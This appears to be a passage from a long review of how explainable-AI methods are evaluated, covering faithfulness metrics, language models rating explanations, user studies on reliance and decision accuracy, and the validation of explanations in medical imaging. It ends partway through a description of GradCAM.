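The largest comparison, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024), applied 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics to nine datasets of photographs, three-dimensional medical data and point clouds (sets of points that trace an object's surface). It used several kinds of network and produced 326,790 saliency maps.

Their faithfulness results for images show how much depends on the metric. These are the ranks of four methods out of 17 on five of the eleven faithfulness metrics:

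| Method | Pixel flipping | Insertion | Deletion | ROAD | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP Attention | 1 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 17 |
| Expected Gradients | 4 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| LRP | 14 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 1 |
| LIME | 17 | 17 | 17 | 10 | 9 |

The first four metrics all remove or restore pixels, and they agree fairly well. Sufficiency, which here means that images with similar explanations get the same prediction, nearly reverses the ranking of the methods. A researcher who wanted to promote LRP could report sufficiency alone. Averaging the ranks doesn't help much. LRP Attention came first on three metrics and last on one, but its average rank over all eleven is 7.5, which makes it look ordinary. Klein and colleagues therefore report the spread of the ranks beside the average.

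They also tested whether the metrics' ranks for each method were closer together than random ranks would be. The ranks were closer in only about 27% of cases for four of the methods, including occlusion (which covers parts of the image in turn), but in a large majority of cases for three others, including Expected Gradients.

Within one kind of data, however, rankings stayed mostly the same across datasets and networks. This is compatible with the instability that Tomsett and colleagues found from image to image, because averaging over many images smooths out those differences.

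Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice and describe it as consistently among the best for faithfulness and robustness. However, its average faithfulness rank on point clouds was 8.0 out of 14, and it came last on every complexity metric for images.

The three complexity metrics agreed with one another almost perfectly, but Klein and colleagues trust them least. All three treat each pixel separately, so they give a better score to a map with a few scattered bright pixels than to one with a single compact region, which most people would find simpler. Agreement between metrics can therefore come from a shared flaw. On the medical data, three faithfulness metrics produced the same ranking of all 17 methods, mostly in the order the methods are listed, which looks more like ties or a computing fault than agreement.

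### Work since 2025

More recent papers have not resolved the disagreement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy with a reporting checklist, advises researchers to report several metrics, including where they disagree, and not to treat any single one as authoritative. The advice is sensible, but the evidence the paper cites for it is the experiment by Tomsett and colleagues on one small network. The results from Klein and colleagues would support it better. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* reports that different criteria for faithfulness also rank the same pair of rationales differently. Rationales are explanations that select important features without giving them weights.

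None of the three large experiments used tabular data, such as a bank's loan files. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) compares five metrics on this kind of data, including the single-input metric that performed so badly in Tomsett and colleagues' tests. That metric may well work better here, because one field among twenty in a loan application can decide the outcome. In an image, one pixel among 1,024 hardly affects a network's output, so the measured changes are mostly noise.

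### When explanation methods disagree

The choice of metric would matter less if explanation methods produced the same results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 84% said they had come across conflicting explanations in their daily work. This figure doesn't measure what share of explanations conflict.

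For our loan applicant, one method might rank card use first and another the missed payment. The data scientist could test which explanation is more faithful, but deletion tests can give opposite results depending on the replacement value. Without a reason to prefer one test, she can only choose the method she usually uses or the explanation that looks right. Krishna and colleagues call for principled metrics that would help data scientists recognise the reliable explanation. They also suggest rethinking explanation methods from scratch, around shared principles that would prevent such conflicts.

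The two methods may conflict because they compare the applicant with different groups, so the conflict doesn't prove that either is faulty. If the groups do differ, a bank that discarded one method would lose a correct answer to a slightly different question.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a more drastic solution than earlier work by training the model so that explanation methods agree about it. The engineer can set how much disagreement to allow. This could help if it produced a simpler model that every method describes correctly. But the bank would then be using a different model, and the methods could still agree on a wrong explanation.

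### Scores and human performance

Even if researchers agreed on one faithfulness metric, they would still need to know whether better scores mean better results for users. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked people to classify photographs with help from an AI and its attribution maps. Some photographs came from ImageNet and others showed dog breeds that are hard to tell apart. The researchers also altered some images to fool the AI.

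"The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores" (2021) tested maps that highlight the parts of an image that most influenced an AI's classification. Automatic scores for the maps correlated poorly with the performance of the person and AI together. Overall, the maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar images from the training data. When the task was to identify dog breeds, people with maps did worse than the AI would have done alone.

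Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger study with 1,150 participants. They tested how well attribution methods helped people understand an AI system in three realistic scenarios, and found that the same method could be far more helpful in one than in another. A top benchmark rank alone therefore doesn't show whether a method will help in a new setting. Colin and colleagues conclude that improving attribution scores isn't enough and that people also need other kinds of information.

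A faithful map could still fail to help a person judge whether the AI's answer is right, because it shows only which parts of the image the AI used. Suppose the AI identifies a dog's breed from its ears, and the map highlights the ears. The map is correct, but it would look much the same if the AI had confused two breeds with similar ears. Similar photographs from the training data at least give the person something to compare the dog with.

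For the same reason, a poor correlation with human performance doesn't show that a metric measures faithfulness badly, since even a perfect measure could correlate poorly if faithful explanations didn't help with the task. These experiments are evidence against using a good automated score as a substitute for a test with users.

Both are from 2021, and the AI systems and explanations that people use have changed considerably since then. A more recent experiment compares automatic ratings with people's opinions instead of their performance.

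### Language models as raters

In *XAI-Arena*, Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) used a large language model, GPT-5.4, to rate explanations from five common methods applied to tabular data. They told it to act as a machine-learning developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user, and to score each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, actionability and faithfulness. The model produced 138,016 ratings.

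To check the model's ratings against human opinion, the researchers recruited 48 people online. Each person rated explanations for a single task, predicting whether a telephone company's customer would leave. The main comparison used four text explanations, each rated on eight qualities, which gave 32 pairs of average ratings. The correlation between the model's ratings and people's was 0.693.

That figure is weaker evidence than it seems that GPT-5.4 can tell good explanations from bad ones. Across the whole study, its ratings averaged 5.70 for clarity but only 2.89 for actionability. If people also rate clarity higher than actionability, pooling ratings across qualities will produce a high correlation even when people and GPT-5.4 disagree about which explanation is best.

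The results for single qualities avoid this problem, but each is based on only four explanations. The model and the people ranked the explanations in the same order for transparency (a correlation of 1) and in almost the opposite order for actionability (−0.894). Two random orderings of four items match exactly one time in 24, on average, so neither result is strong evidence. Fleischhauer and colleagues describe these figures as exploratory.

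An earlier study, *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (2024), used more varied text. It reports correlations between ChatGPT's ratings and human ratings of 0.636 to 0.888, weaker for clarity than for informativeness. The two studies' figures aren't comparable enough to show whether language models have become better at rating explanations.

Even perfect agreement with people would not show that the language model can recognise a faithful explanation. The people who rated faithfulness were asked "How closely does the explanation reflect the real reasoning of the ML model?" but had no way to examine that reasoning. They might well prefer a plausible but false explanation, and a language model that predicted their ratings perfectly would make the same mistake.

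GPT-5.4 couldn't inspect the prediction model either. It received the prediction, some of the input values, and the names of the model type and the explanation method. It could therefore have rated faithfulness largely by the method's reputation, since much published text describes SHAP as principled. The explanation method accounted for about 87% of the variation in the faithfulness ratings, which is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

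Fleischhauer and colleagues also compared these ratings with automated metrics for SHAP and LIME. The correlation with a deletion test was −0.127, so GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings were almost unrelated to the effect of removing the top inputs. Correlations with three measures of stability were between 0.66 and 0.75. But SHAP was generally more stable and more highly rated than LIME, which could produce these correlations even if the ratings didn't depend on stability.

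The ratings aren't evidence of better decisions either. Actionability was rated by how much the explanation would help someone "take the right next step", but nobody acted on the explanations, so there were no decisions to check. Fleischhauer and colleagues suggest using the ratings to screen many explanations and choose which ones to test on people, rather than to replace human studies. This is reasonable for clarity but risky for faithfulness, because the screening could discard true explanations that look odd.

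### The case for automated metrics

Automated metrics have a similar use, and here they have an advantage over ratings because many of them run the model. They can also help rule out a bad method without the effort of a user study. Zhou and colleagues assigned labels at random to a set of reviews, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in the reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Only the articles now carried information about the label. A model trained on these texts was over 97% accurate, so it must have been using them. Its attention weights, which people often read as explanations, were a poor explanation here, because only 8.6% of the total weight fell on articles, which made up 7.9% of the words.

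A method can rank poorly on most metrics even when the top-ranked methods differ from one metric to another. In the image results from Klein and colleagues, LIME ranked last or second to last of the 17 methods on seven of the eleven faithfulness metrics. That is a good reason to consider other methods before paying for a user study of LIME with photographs.

The cost argument is much stronger for experiments in which radiologists or loan officers do their real work than for simple ratings. For simple ratings, Fleischhauer and colleagues paid 48 participants £6.50 each, or £312 in total.

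Like Jacovi and Goldberg, defenders of automated metrics also argue that people are the wrong judges of faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues accept tests with people as the gold standard for whether explanations help, but cite evidence that ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and the participants' cultural background. People also tend to give lower ratings to an explanation that is true but unexpected. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes the reverse error, in which people accept a saliency map because it highlights the object they would have looked at, but still calls human inspection useful for debugging.

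But a method's failure on an automated metric applies only to the setting in which it was tested. LIME, which did badly on photographs, had the best average faithfulness rank of all 14 methods on point clouds. Guided backpropagation failed the original randomisation test on image classifiers, but *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reports that a smoothed version passed on a network that locates objects. A bank that wanted to screen explanation methods this way would have to run the tests on its own model and applicants' data.

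## Experiments on whether explanations help people

Researchers often ask participants how much they trust a system or how satisfied they are, and less often test whether explanations improve their decisions. An experiment with participants therefore doesn't necessarily show whether explanations help them. When researchers do test decisions, the result depends on what they compare the explanations with.

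### What user studies measure

Rong and colleagues classified the 97 papers in their survey by the outcomes that researchers had measured. These are the main ones:

| Outcome | A typical way to measure it | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Ask people, or count how often they follow the advice | 31 |
| Actual understanding | Have people predict the model's output | 25 |
| Perceived understanding | Ask people whether they understand the model | 22 |
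| Performance with the AI's help | Count correct decisions | 20 |
| Detection of faults in the model | Count the errors or biases that people find | 15 |
| Satisfaction | Have people rate the system or its explanations | 10 |

Many papers measured several outcomes, so the numbers overlap. Only about a fifth of the papers measured how well people performed with AI help. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 107 experiments and also found that only a small share measured task performance. Many of the experiments used a mock-up instead of a working AI system, which lets researchers control how often the advice is right.

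*On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 user studies and found that researchers measured trust much more often than some other outcomes. This is partly a result of the review's search, which returned only papers that contained "trust", "cognitive load" or "engagement".

Researchers measure trust with questionnaires or by observing behaviour. The simplest questionnaires have a single item, such as "I trust the system's recommendation". Researchers who observe behaviour usually count how often people agree with the model's advice. Agreement is good only if the advice is right, so some researchers count agreement with right and wrong advice separately.

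When the decision is a number, researchers can also calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a loan officer thinks an applicant has a 10% chance of defaulting. The model's estimate is 30%, and she changes hers to 20%. The weight is (20 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 0.5, because she moved halfway towards the model's estimate. The weight doesn't show whether she was right to change her estimate.

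To measure satisfaction, Hoffman and colleagues developed the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which asks people how far they agree with statements about an explanation, such as that it is satisfying or has enough detail. According to Mangold and colleagues, it is the only questionnaire on satisfaction with AI explanations that has been validated, meaning tested to see whether it measures what it is supposed to. Most researchers write their own questions. In the 65 studies, one of the 15 questionnaires on satisfaction with explanations was validated, and four of the 28 on trust were at least partly validated.

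Only 26 of the 65 studies asked participants how useful or satisfying the explanations themselves were. The others asked about the system as a whole or measured something else. A loan officer may rate her software highly because it is fast, so a high rating isn't evidence that she reads its explanations.

To measure actual understanding, researchers most often ask people to predict the model's output, a test called forward simulation. This is difficult when the model is complicated, so some researchers ask easier questions, such as which inputs the model uses or whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score. Others ask people to predict when the model will be wrong, which is closer to what an officer needs to know.

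### When ratings and substitute tasks mislead

Forward simulation is a substitute for the task that people would really do with the AI's help. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether it is a good substitute in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. In one experiment, participants used explanations to predict the AI's decision. In another, they made the decisions themselves with the AI's help. The results of the first experiment did not predict those of the second. Participants' ratings of trust and preference did not predict their performance either, even on the task they had just done.

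The two tasks unsurprisingly give different results. A loan officer might learn from the explanations that the model refuses everyone with a recent missed payment. She could then predict its decisions very well, but she still wouldn't know which refused applicants would have repaid, so she would be no better at deciding when to overrule it.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it was badly wrong. Reinhard and colleagues attribute the missed mistakes to the amount of information participants had to take in.

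Another problem with ratings is that people overestimate how well they understand complicated things. Participants in a study by Chromik and colleagues rated their understanding of a model lower after trying to apply that understanding. In the survey by Rong and colleagues, eight papers found that explanations improved perceived understanding and three did not. The results for actual understanding were about evenly divided, and several papers found an improvement for one explanation method or type of data but not for another.

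Researchers still publish ratings as the main evidence for new explanations. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), participants compared two kinds of explanation for a system that identifies fake reviews, highlighted words and text written by a language model. They preferred the text on all six scales, including satisfaction and understandability. The differences were mostly large, from 0.66 to 1.29 standard deviations. These ratings are good evidence that people like the text better, but they don't show whether it makes people better or worse at recognising fake reviews.

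### Comparing advice with and without an explanation

To find out whether explanations improve decisions, a researcher needs at least two groups that receive the same advice, one with explanations and one without. A third group that receives no advice shows whether the advice itself helps.

Suppose three groups of loan officers each decide the same 100 applications. The model is right about 80 of them and wrong about 20. These invented results show how many the average officer in each group gets right:

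| What the officers see | Correct when the model is right (of 80) | Correct when the model is wrong (of 20) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The application | 58 | 12 | 70 |
| The application and the model's advice | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| The application, the advice and an explanation | 76 | 4 | 80 |

A researcher who tested only the first and third groups could correctly report that "explainable AI" raised accuracy from 70% to 80%. But the second group also reached 80% without explanations, so the whole gain came from the advice.

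The explanations also made the officers more willing to agree with the model, whether or not it was right, which the totals don't show. With explanations, they accepted more of the correct advice (95% instead of 90%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (20% instead of 40%).

For a decision with two options, accuracy depends on three numbers:

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

Here p is how often the model is right, a is how often people accept its correct advice, and r is how often they reject its wrong advice. Appropriate reliance means that both a and r are high. If the model is usually right, an explanation that raises a can improve accuracy without making people better at telling good advice from bad.

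In an experiment described in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.007). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call results below 0.05 significant. Participants overruled 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.515). The paper warns against reading these results as evidence that explanations helped people distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice.

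At these rates, explanations would raise accuracy by about 3.3 percentage points if the AI is right 80% of the time, but would make almost no difference if it is right a third of the time. A gain measured with a good model may therefore disappear when the model gets worse, which is when people most need help noticing its mistakes.

### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Since the experiments use different tasks and scales, the analyst first converts each result into a standardised effect:

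effect = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

If officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and explanations add 1 point, the effect is 0.1.

*The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) combined user studies in which people classified things with explained AI advice. People with this advice did better than people without it, but the explanations were not the main reason. A later meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), reached the same conclusion. It found a clear average gain over no support, but only a small additional gain over AI advice alone. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

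Studies with a higher risk of bias, meaning weaknesses in design or reporting that could distort the result, tended to report larger gains. The small additional gain may therefore be an overestimate.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, collected 370 effects from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). They did 0.64 better than people alone (0.53 to 0.74). Both results can be true because people improve with good advice but still reject some of it when they shouldn't.

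In their data, whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference to how well the human and AI together performed compared with the better of the two alone. This is weaker evidence about explanations than a randomised comparison, because experiments with and without explanations also differ in their tasks and participants.

If people often use advice badly, one alternative is not to show it to them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a procedure in which a person and the AI decide independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. The paper compares this with giving people explained advice, using earlier data on 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people and 16 versions of explained AI. The independent procedure was more accurate in 11 of the 16 comparisons, similar in two and worse in three. For dermatologists, explanations added nothing to the AI's advice, while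 the independent procedure raised accuracy by three percentage points. Because the procedure requires a second person for every disagreement, an organization would have to decide whether the extra accuracy justified the additional wages.

### Reviewing payments for fraud

Most of these experiments use simplified tasks and people recruited for the study. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus et al., 2021) instead tested explanations with professional fraud analysts, who decide whether online purchases are legitimate. The experiment used real transactions and a model already in use.

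The analysts first saw only the details of each transaction, then also the model's score, and finally the score with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or a third attribution method, TreeInterpreter. They were most accurate with the transaction details alone, but they also took the longest. Adding the score lowered their accuracy. Adding an explanation from any of the three methods recovered some of the loss, but the analysts were still less accurate than they had been without the model.

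A company that already shows its analysts a score might correctly conclude from this experiment that it should add explanations. If it doesn't yet show them a score, it might correctly conclude from the same results that it should leave the model out altogether, unless it cares more about speed.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment without several simplifications that had made it unlike the way analysts would use the explanations at work. This time, they found no evidence that any of the three methods added anything useful.

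Seemingly minor choices, such as how performance is measured, can decide whether an experiment finds that explanations help. Accuracy, for example, counts a missed £20 fraud and a missed £2,000 fraud as one mistake each. If explanations lead analysts to catch three more of the £20 frauds but miss one more of the £2,000 frauds, their accuracy rises even though the shop loses £1,940 more.

An experiment with specialists may be too small to detect a modest improvement, so finding no evidence of a benefit does not prove that there is none. But the first experiment already met the basic requirements for application-grounded evaluation, with real analysts and real data, and the more realistic version did not reproduce its finding that explanations worked better than scores alone. Researchers therefore need to recruit the right people and also match how those people make decisions and the consequences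 they face.

### Text explanations by language models

A language model can argue for its answer in text that people can read without training, but the argument can be convincing even when the answer is wrong.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with university students. In the first, 27 students solved puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation. They could change their answer after each step. The explanation was either a short text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap showing which parts of the images affected a smaller network's answer.

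The AI's explanations made the students more confident but did not significantly change their accuracy. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the students saw the AI's answer (p < 0.001), and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation (p = 0.960). Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed after the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation (p = 0.010).

The students saw on the screen that the AI was about 76% accurate. But when a student's first answer differed from the AI's, the AI was right only about 52% of the time, according to the percentages in the paper. Always agreeing with the AI in these cases would have been little better than choosing at random whether to agree. These cases are a demanding test of explanations and the most relevant one, because a person who already agrees with the AI doesn't have to decide whether to rely on it.

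The second experiment divided 100 students into five groups of 20. One group solved the puzzles without the AI and got 24.6% right on average. The other four saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a text explanation, a heatmap, or the probability that the network gave to each option. These groups scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. All four did significantly better than the group without the AI, but they did not differ significantly from one another (adjusted p = 1.000 for each comparison).

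Each of the four groups saw six correct and four incorrect answers from the AI, so a student who always accepted its answer would have scored 60%. Only the group with probabilities did better than this, by half a percentage point.

Students with text explanations found the right answer after wrong advice 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those with probabilities. The differences between the groups were just short of significance (p = 0.055), but with 20 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. It also couldn't isolate the effect of the explanations, because Cohen and colleagues used different AI models for different groups and selected the puzzles to match each model's errors.

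The third experiment gave the opposite picture. Eighty students answered questions about logical arguments from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, and Cohen and colleagues again chose questions so that it was right on six out of ten. These were the results for the four groups:

| What the students saw with the AI's answer | Accepted correct advice | Found the right answer after wrong advice | Accuracy |
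|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Text by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Text by human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The group with ChatGPT-5's explanations was significantly more accurate than every other group (p < 0.001) and was the only one to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. Unlike the participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, these students used the advice better in both respects, but they still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

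The evidence for improvement is weaker for correcting mistakes than for accuracy. Cohen and colleagues report that the groups differed significantly in both, but they give the same test statistic, 22.30, for each. The two calculations use different data, so this is probably a copying error. They also compare individual groups only on accuracy, not on correcting mistakes. The experiment had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show how much the advice helped.

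Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit the LSAT because its questions are also text, while students would have to translate a written explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in the AI model, the quality of the explanations and the usefulness of the probabilities. ChatGPT-5 often assigned high probabilities to wrong answers, which gave students little warning of its mistakes.

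For the LSAT explanations, ChatGPT-5 was prompted to describe how each of the four options related to the question, so a student could use the text to compare the arguments for different answers. The experiment shows that the text was useful, but not whether it faithfully reflected how the model chose its answer.

An earlier version of the abstract claimed that trust, confidence and perceived clarity poorly predicted how well people and AI performed together. The revised paper says more cautiously that researchers should not rely on such measures alone, and its results support the change. In the second and third experiments, the kind of explanation or other support that students rated highest also produced the highest accuracy. Only the first experiment clearly showed a mismatch, since confidence rose but accuracy did not.

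Written explanations had a less favourable result in a business experiment. According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a blog post by the company Okoone, 228 experienced evaluators assessed nearly 50 entries to an innovation challenge at MIT. They worked without AI, with a language model's recommendation, or with its recommendation and written reasons. The post reports that the reasons could make a recommendation more persuasive without making decisions more accurate. It is harder to check whether a new business idea is promising than to check an LSAT argument, which may explain some of the difference.

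### Tasks where people can check the answer

Explanations could help a lot in some tasks and do harm in others even if their average effect is small. The statistical models in Haag's meta-analysis allow for this, since they assume that the true effect varies between studies. The difference between the puzzles and the LSAT questions is consistent with such variation.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a way to work out in advance whether an explanation could help. The method estimates how accurate an ideal decision-maker could be using only the information in people's unaided decisions, and how much that accuracy would improve with the information in the explanation. If the improvement is close to zero, the explanation adds almost nothing to what people already know, and they can't be expected to benefit from it.

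The paper applies this method to two earlier experiments. In one, participants judged whether a text was deceptive, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, they judged whether a text was positive or negative. Explanations didn't help much there, and the calculation showed that they offered little information that people lacked. For example, someone who reads "the food was awful" already knows the reviewer's opinion without a highlight on "awful".

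Similarly, if the application form already shows our loan officer the missed payment, an attribution that points to it may give her no new information about whether the applicant will repay. It shows her what the model used, which could still matter if the model had used something obviously irrelevant. A bank could first have a small group of officers use its model without explanations, then choose explanations that supply what they missed.

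An explanation can also help by giving people something to check. Checking each step of a calculation is usually easier than doing the calculation, and a person who finds a mistake has a good reason to reject the answer. An attribution for a loan decision can't be checked this way, because it doesn't show whether the applicant will repay.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment on fact-checking, where people can compare a claim with the evidence. Participants saw highlighted words, a written explanation or the model's step-by-step reasoning. None of these increased overreliance compared with no explanation. Participants often used the evidence to recognise explanations that were persuasive but misleading. Those who said they relied more on the AI tended to use the explanations more, while those who relied on it less tended to use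 the evidence. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that much of people's protection from bad advice came from the evidence.

The benefit can also depend on who receives the explanation. Paleja and colleagues found that explanations improved novices' performance but worsened experts' performance. Feng and Boyd-Graber found that novices and experts gained from different kinds of explanation. A study with equal numbers of both could find no overall effect because one group's gain offset the other's loss.

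These replies show that some explanations could be useful despite the averages, but we still can't assume that a particular explanation will help. For example, a benefit found in deception detection or LSAT questions doesn't establish that explanations will improve a bank's loan decisions.

### Debugging, contesting and learning

Accuracy on individual decisions is also a narrow measure of usefulness. A developer may need an explanation just once, to find a fault in the model. An experiment that measures only how well loan officers decide cases would miss this benefit.

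Rong and colleagues found mixed results for debugging. In one experiment, participants noticed discrimination in a model's decisions with 88.9% accuracy, and 66.7% could describe it. In another, they found about half of the model's wrong decisions and biases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found a lower detection rate for wrong predictions. A high detection rate by itself doesn't show that the explanations helped, because participants might have found the same faults from the predictions alone.

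Researchers can test this with the same comparison they use for advice. They could build a loan model that discriminates by postcode, give one group of developers only its predictions and another group the predictions with explanations, and count how many in each group find the problem. *Explanations are a Means to an End* applies its method to a related task, in which people use one of five kinds of explanation to audit a model for undesirable behaviour.

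Suppose a bank refuses an applicant a loan after recording another customer's missed payment against her name. An explanation that mentions the missed payment would let her discover the error and contest the refusal, even if it didn't help the loan officer. Many studies instead measure whether people think a decision is fair, and Rong and colleagues conclude that explanations are not good at convincing people that models are fair. Failing to convince them may be a good result when the model is unfair. To measure whether explanations help people contest decisions, researchers could plant mistakes in some applicants' files and count how many of those applicants challenge them.

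Explanations might also teach people to make better decisions without the AI. Reinhard and colleagues include learning among the outcomes studied, but researchers paid it much less attention than trust or acceptance of advice. Measuring learning requires a later test without the AI. For example, a junior loan officer who spent a month reading good explanations might do better on that test than one who saw only the model's decisions, even if both were equally accurate with the model's help.

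## Reviews of explanations in medicine

In medicine, it is usually clear who an explanation is for, and several reviewers have checked whether those people tested it. Medical researchers ask clinicians about explanations fairly often but rarely test whether the explanations are faithful. Fewer researchers have measured whether explanations improve clinicians' diagnoses, and their results are less favourable than clinicians' opinions of the explanations.

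### Dental imaging, cancer imaging and speech

Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, searched six databases for studies that applied AI with some form of explanation to dental images. They screened 1,093 records and kept 61 studies, which they sorted by the main way the researchers had evaluated the explanations:

| Main evaluation | Studies | Share |
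|---|---|---|
| Qualitative assessment, mostly looking at heatmaps | 27 | 44.3% |
| Review by experts | 12 | 19.7% |
| Quantitative analysis | 8 | 13.1% |
| Overlap with a marked area | 6 | 9.8% |
| Other, such as usability tests or a questionnaire | 8 | 13.1% |

Some of the quantitative analyses measured how brightness was distributed across a heatmap. These measurements don't show whether the model relied on the bright areas, so Al-Hammad and colleagues did not count them as tests of faithfulness. They found no faithfulness tests in the 61 studies, though a less strict reviewer might have counted two studies that used ablation, which means removing something and measuring the effect.

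The review also recorded whether each study included particular checks, even if these weren't the main evaluation. Experts reviewed the explanations in 28 studies (45.9%), and 16 (26.2%) included a reader study. In 56 studies, the researchers checked whether the highlighted area made anatomical sense, usually by eye. Only one study measured clinicians' trust.

Al-Hammad and colleagues counted any structured evaluation in which people assess cases or model outputs as a reader study, even if it had no comparison group without explanations. The 26.2% therefore doesn't measure how often researchers tested whether explanations help dentists.

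Cancer imaging has a much larger literature. In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026) carried out a scoping review, which maps a field instead of answering one narrow question. They searched two databases for papers from 2017 to 2024 and included 371 of the 2,715 records they found. In 178 of these studies (48%), the researchers reported no validation of the explanations.

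Of the other 193, 104 used experts or users, 74 used mixed methods, 10 used quantitative metrics and 8 compared the explanations with clinical knowledge. A few studies fell into more than one category. Fotopoulos and colleagues call the quantitative category "performance-based" in their methods, so some of the ten may have measured the model's accuracy instead of the quality of its explanations. Some of the 74 mixed evaluations may also have included metrics. If all of them did, up to 84 studies, or 23%, used metrics, compared with 3% if none did.

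The smallest of these reviews, *A systematic review of explainable artificial intelligence methods for speech-based cognitive decline* (Shankar, Goh and colleagues, 2025), covers AI that analyses speech for signs of dementia. It found 2,077 records and included 13 studies. Five formally evaluated their explanations by technical means, but only one of these tested faithfulness. Three had experts review the explanations. The review gives average ratings from medical professionals, such as 3.96 out of 5 for interpretability, but its table of studies shows that all of these ratings come from one study.

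Shankar and colleagues are encouraged that different explanation methods repeatedly identified the same signs, including longer pauses and a smaller vocabulary, which doctors already associate with dementia. This agreement is good evidence that the signs are present in the recordings, but weaker evidence that an explanation is true of a particular model, because matching what doctors expect shows only that the explanation is plausible. The studies were also less independent than they appear, since six used data from the same research challenge, and most of those six used data from the same 156 people.

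Evaluations of explanations for other clinical software have similar gaps. *Integrating Multi-Omics and Medical Imaging in Artificial Intelligence-Based Cancer Research* describes a review of clinical decision support in which Abbas and colleagues found little evaluation of the explanations' fidelity and sparse reporting of clinicians' trust.

### The contrast with machine-learning conferences

Machine-learning researchers have nearly the opposite habits, judging by the figures from Moshkovitz and colleagues in the first row:

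| Papers | Evaluation with people | Technical evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning conferences, 617 papers | 11% claimed a user study | 56% claimed to test faithfulness |
| Dental imaging, 61 studies | 46% had expert review, 26% a reader study | None tested faithfulness |
| Cancer imaging, 371 studies | 28% used experts or users, or up to 48% with mixed methods | 3% used metrics, or up to 23% with mixed methods |
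| Speech and dementia, 13 studies | 3 had expert review, 3 a user study | 1 tested faithfulness |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the conference figures count claims and each team of medical reviewers used its own categories. But different definitions alone can't explain a gap between 56% and zero.

This is probably partly because the papers have different aims. Most of the conference papers introduce a new explanation method, so they have to show that it works. Dental researchers typically train a model to find tooth decay and add a standard explanation method, which they may assume its inventors have already tested. In the dental review, GradCAM made up 36 of the 76 uses of an explanation method. GradCAM passed the original randomisation test on photographs, but that result is weak evidence about how it performs on a different network trained on dental X-rays.

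Medical researchers also have easier access to experts, because their teams often include clinicians. Expert review can therefore mean anything from an assessment by a panel of independent radiologists to a co-author's agreement that the heatmaps looked right, and the independent assessment deserves much more weight.

### What each check can show

GradCAM is a good method for seeing what expert review can miss. The last convolutional layer of an image network contains many small grids of numbers, A₁, A₂ and so on, each recording where in the image the network detected some pattern. GradCAM gives each grid a weight wₖ, which is the average effect that a tiny increase in the grid's numbers would have on the score for the diagnosis. It then adds up the weighted grids and discards negative values:

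heatmap = max(0, Σ wₖAₖ)

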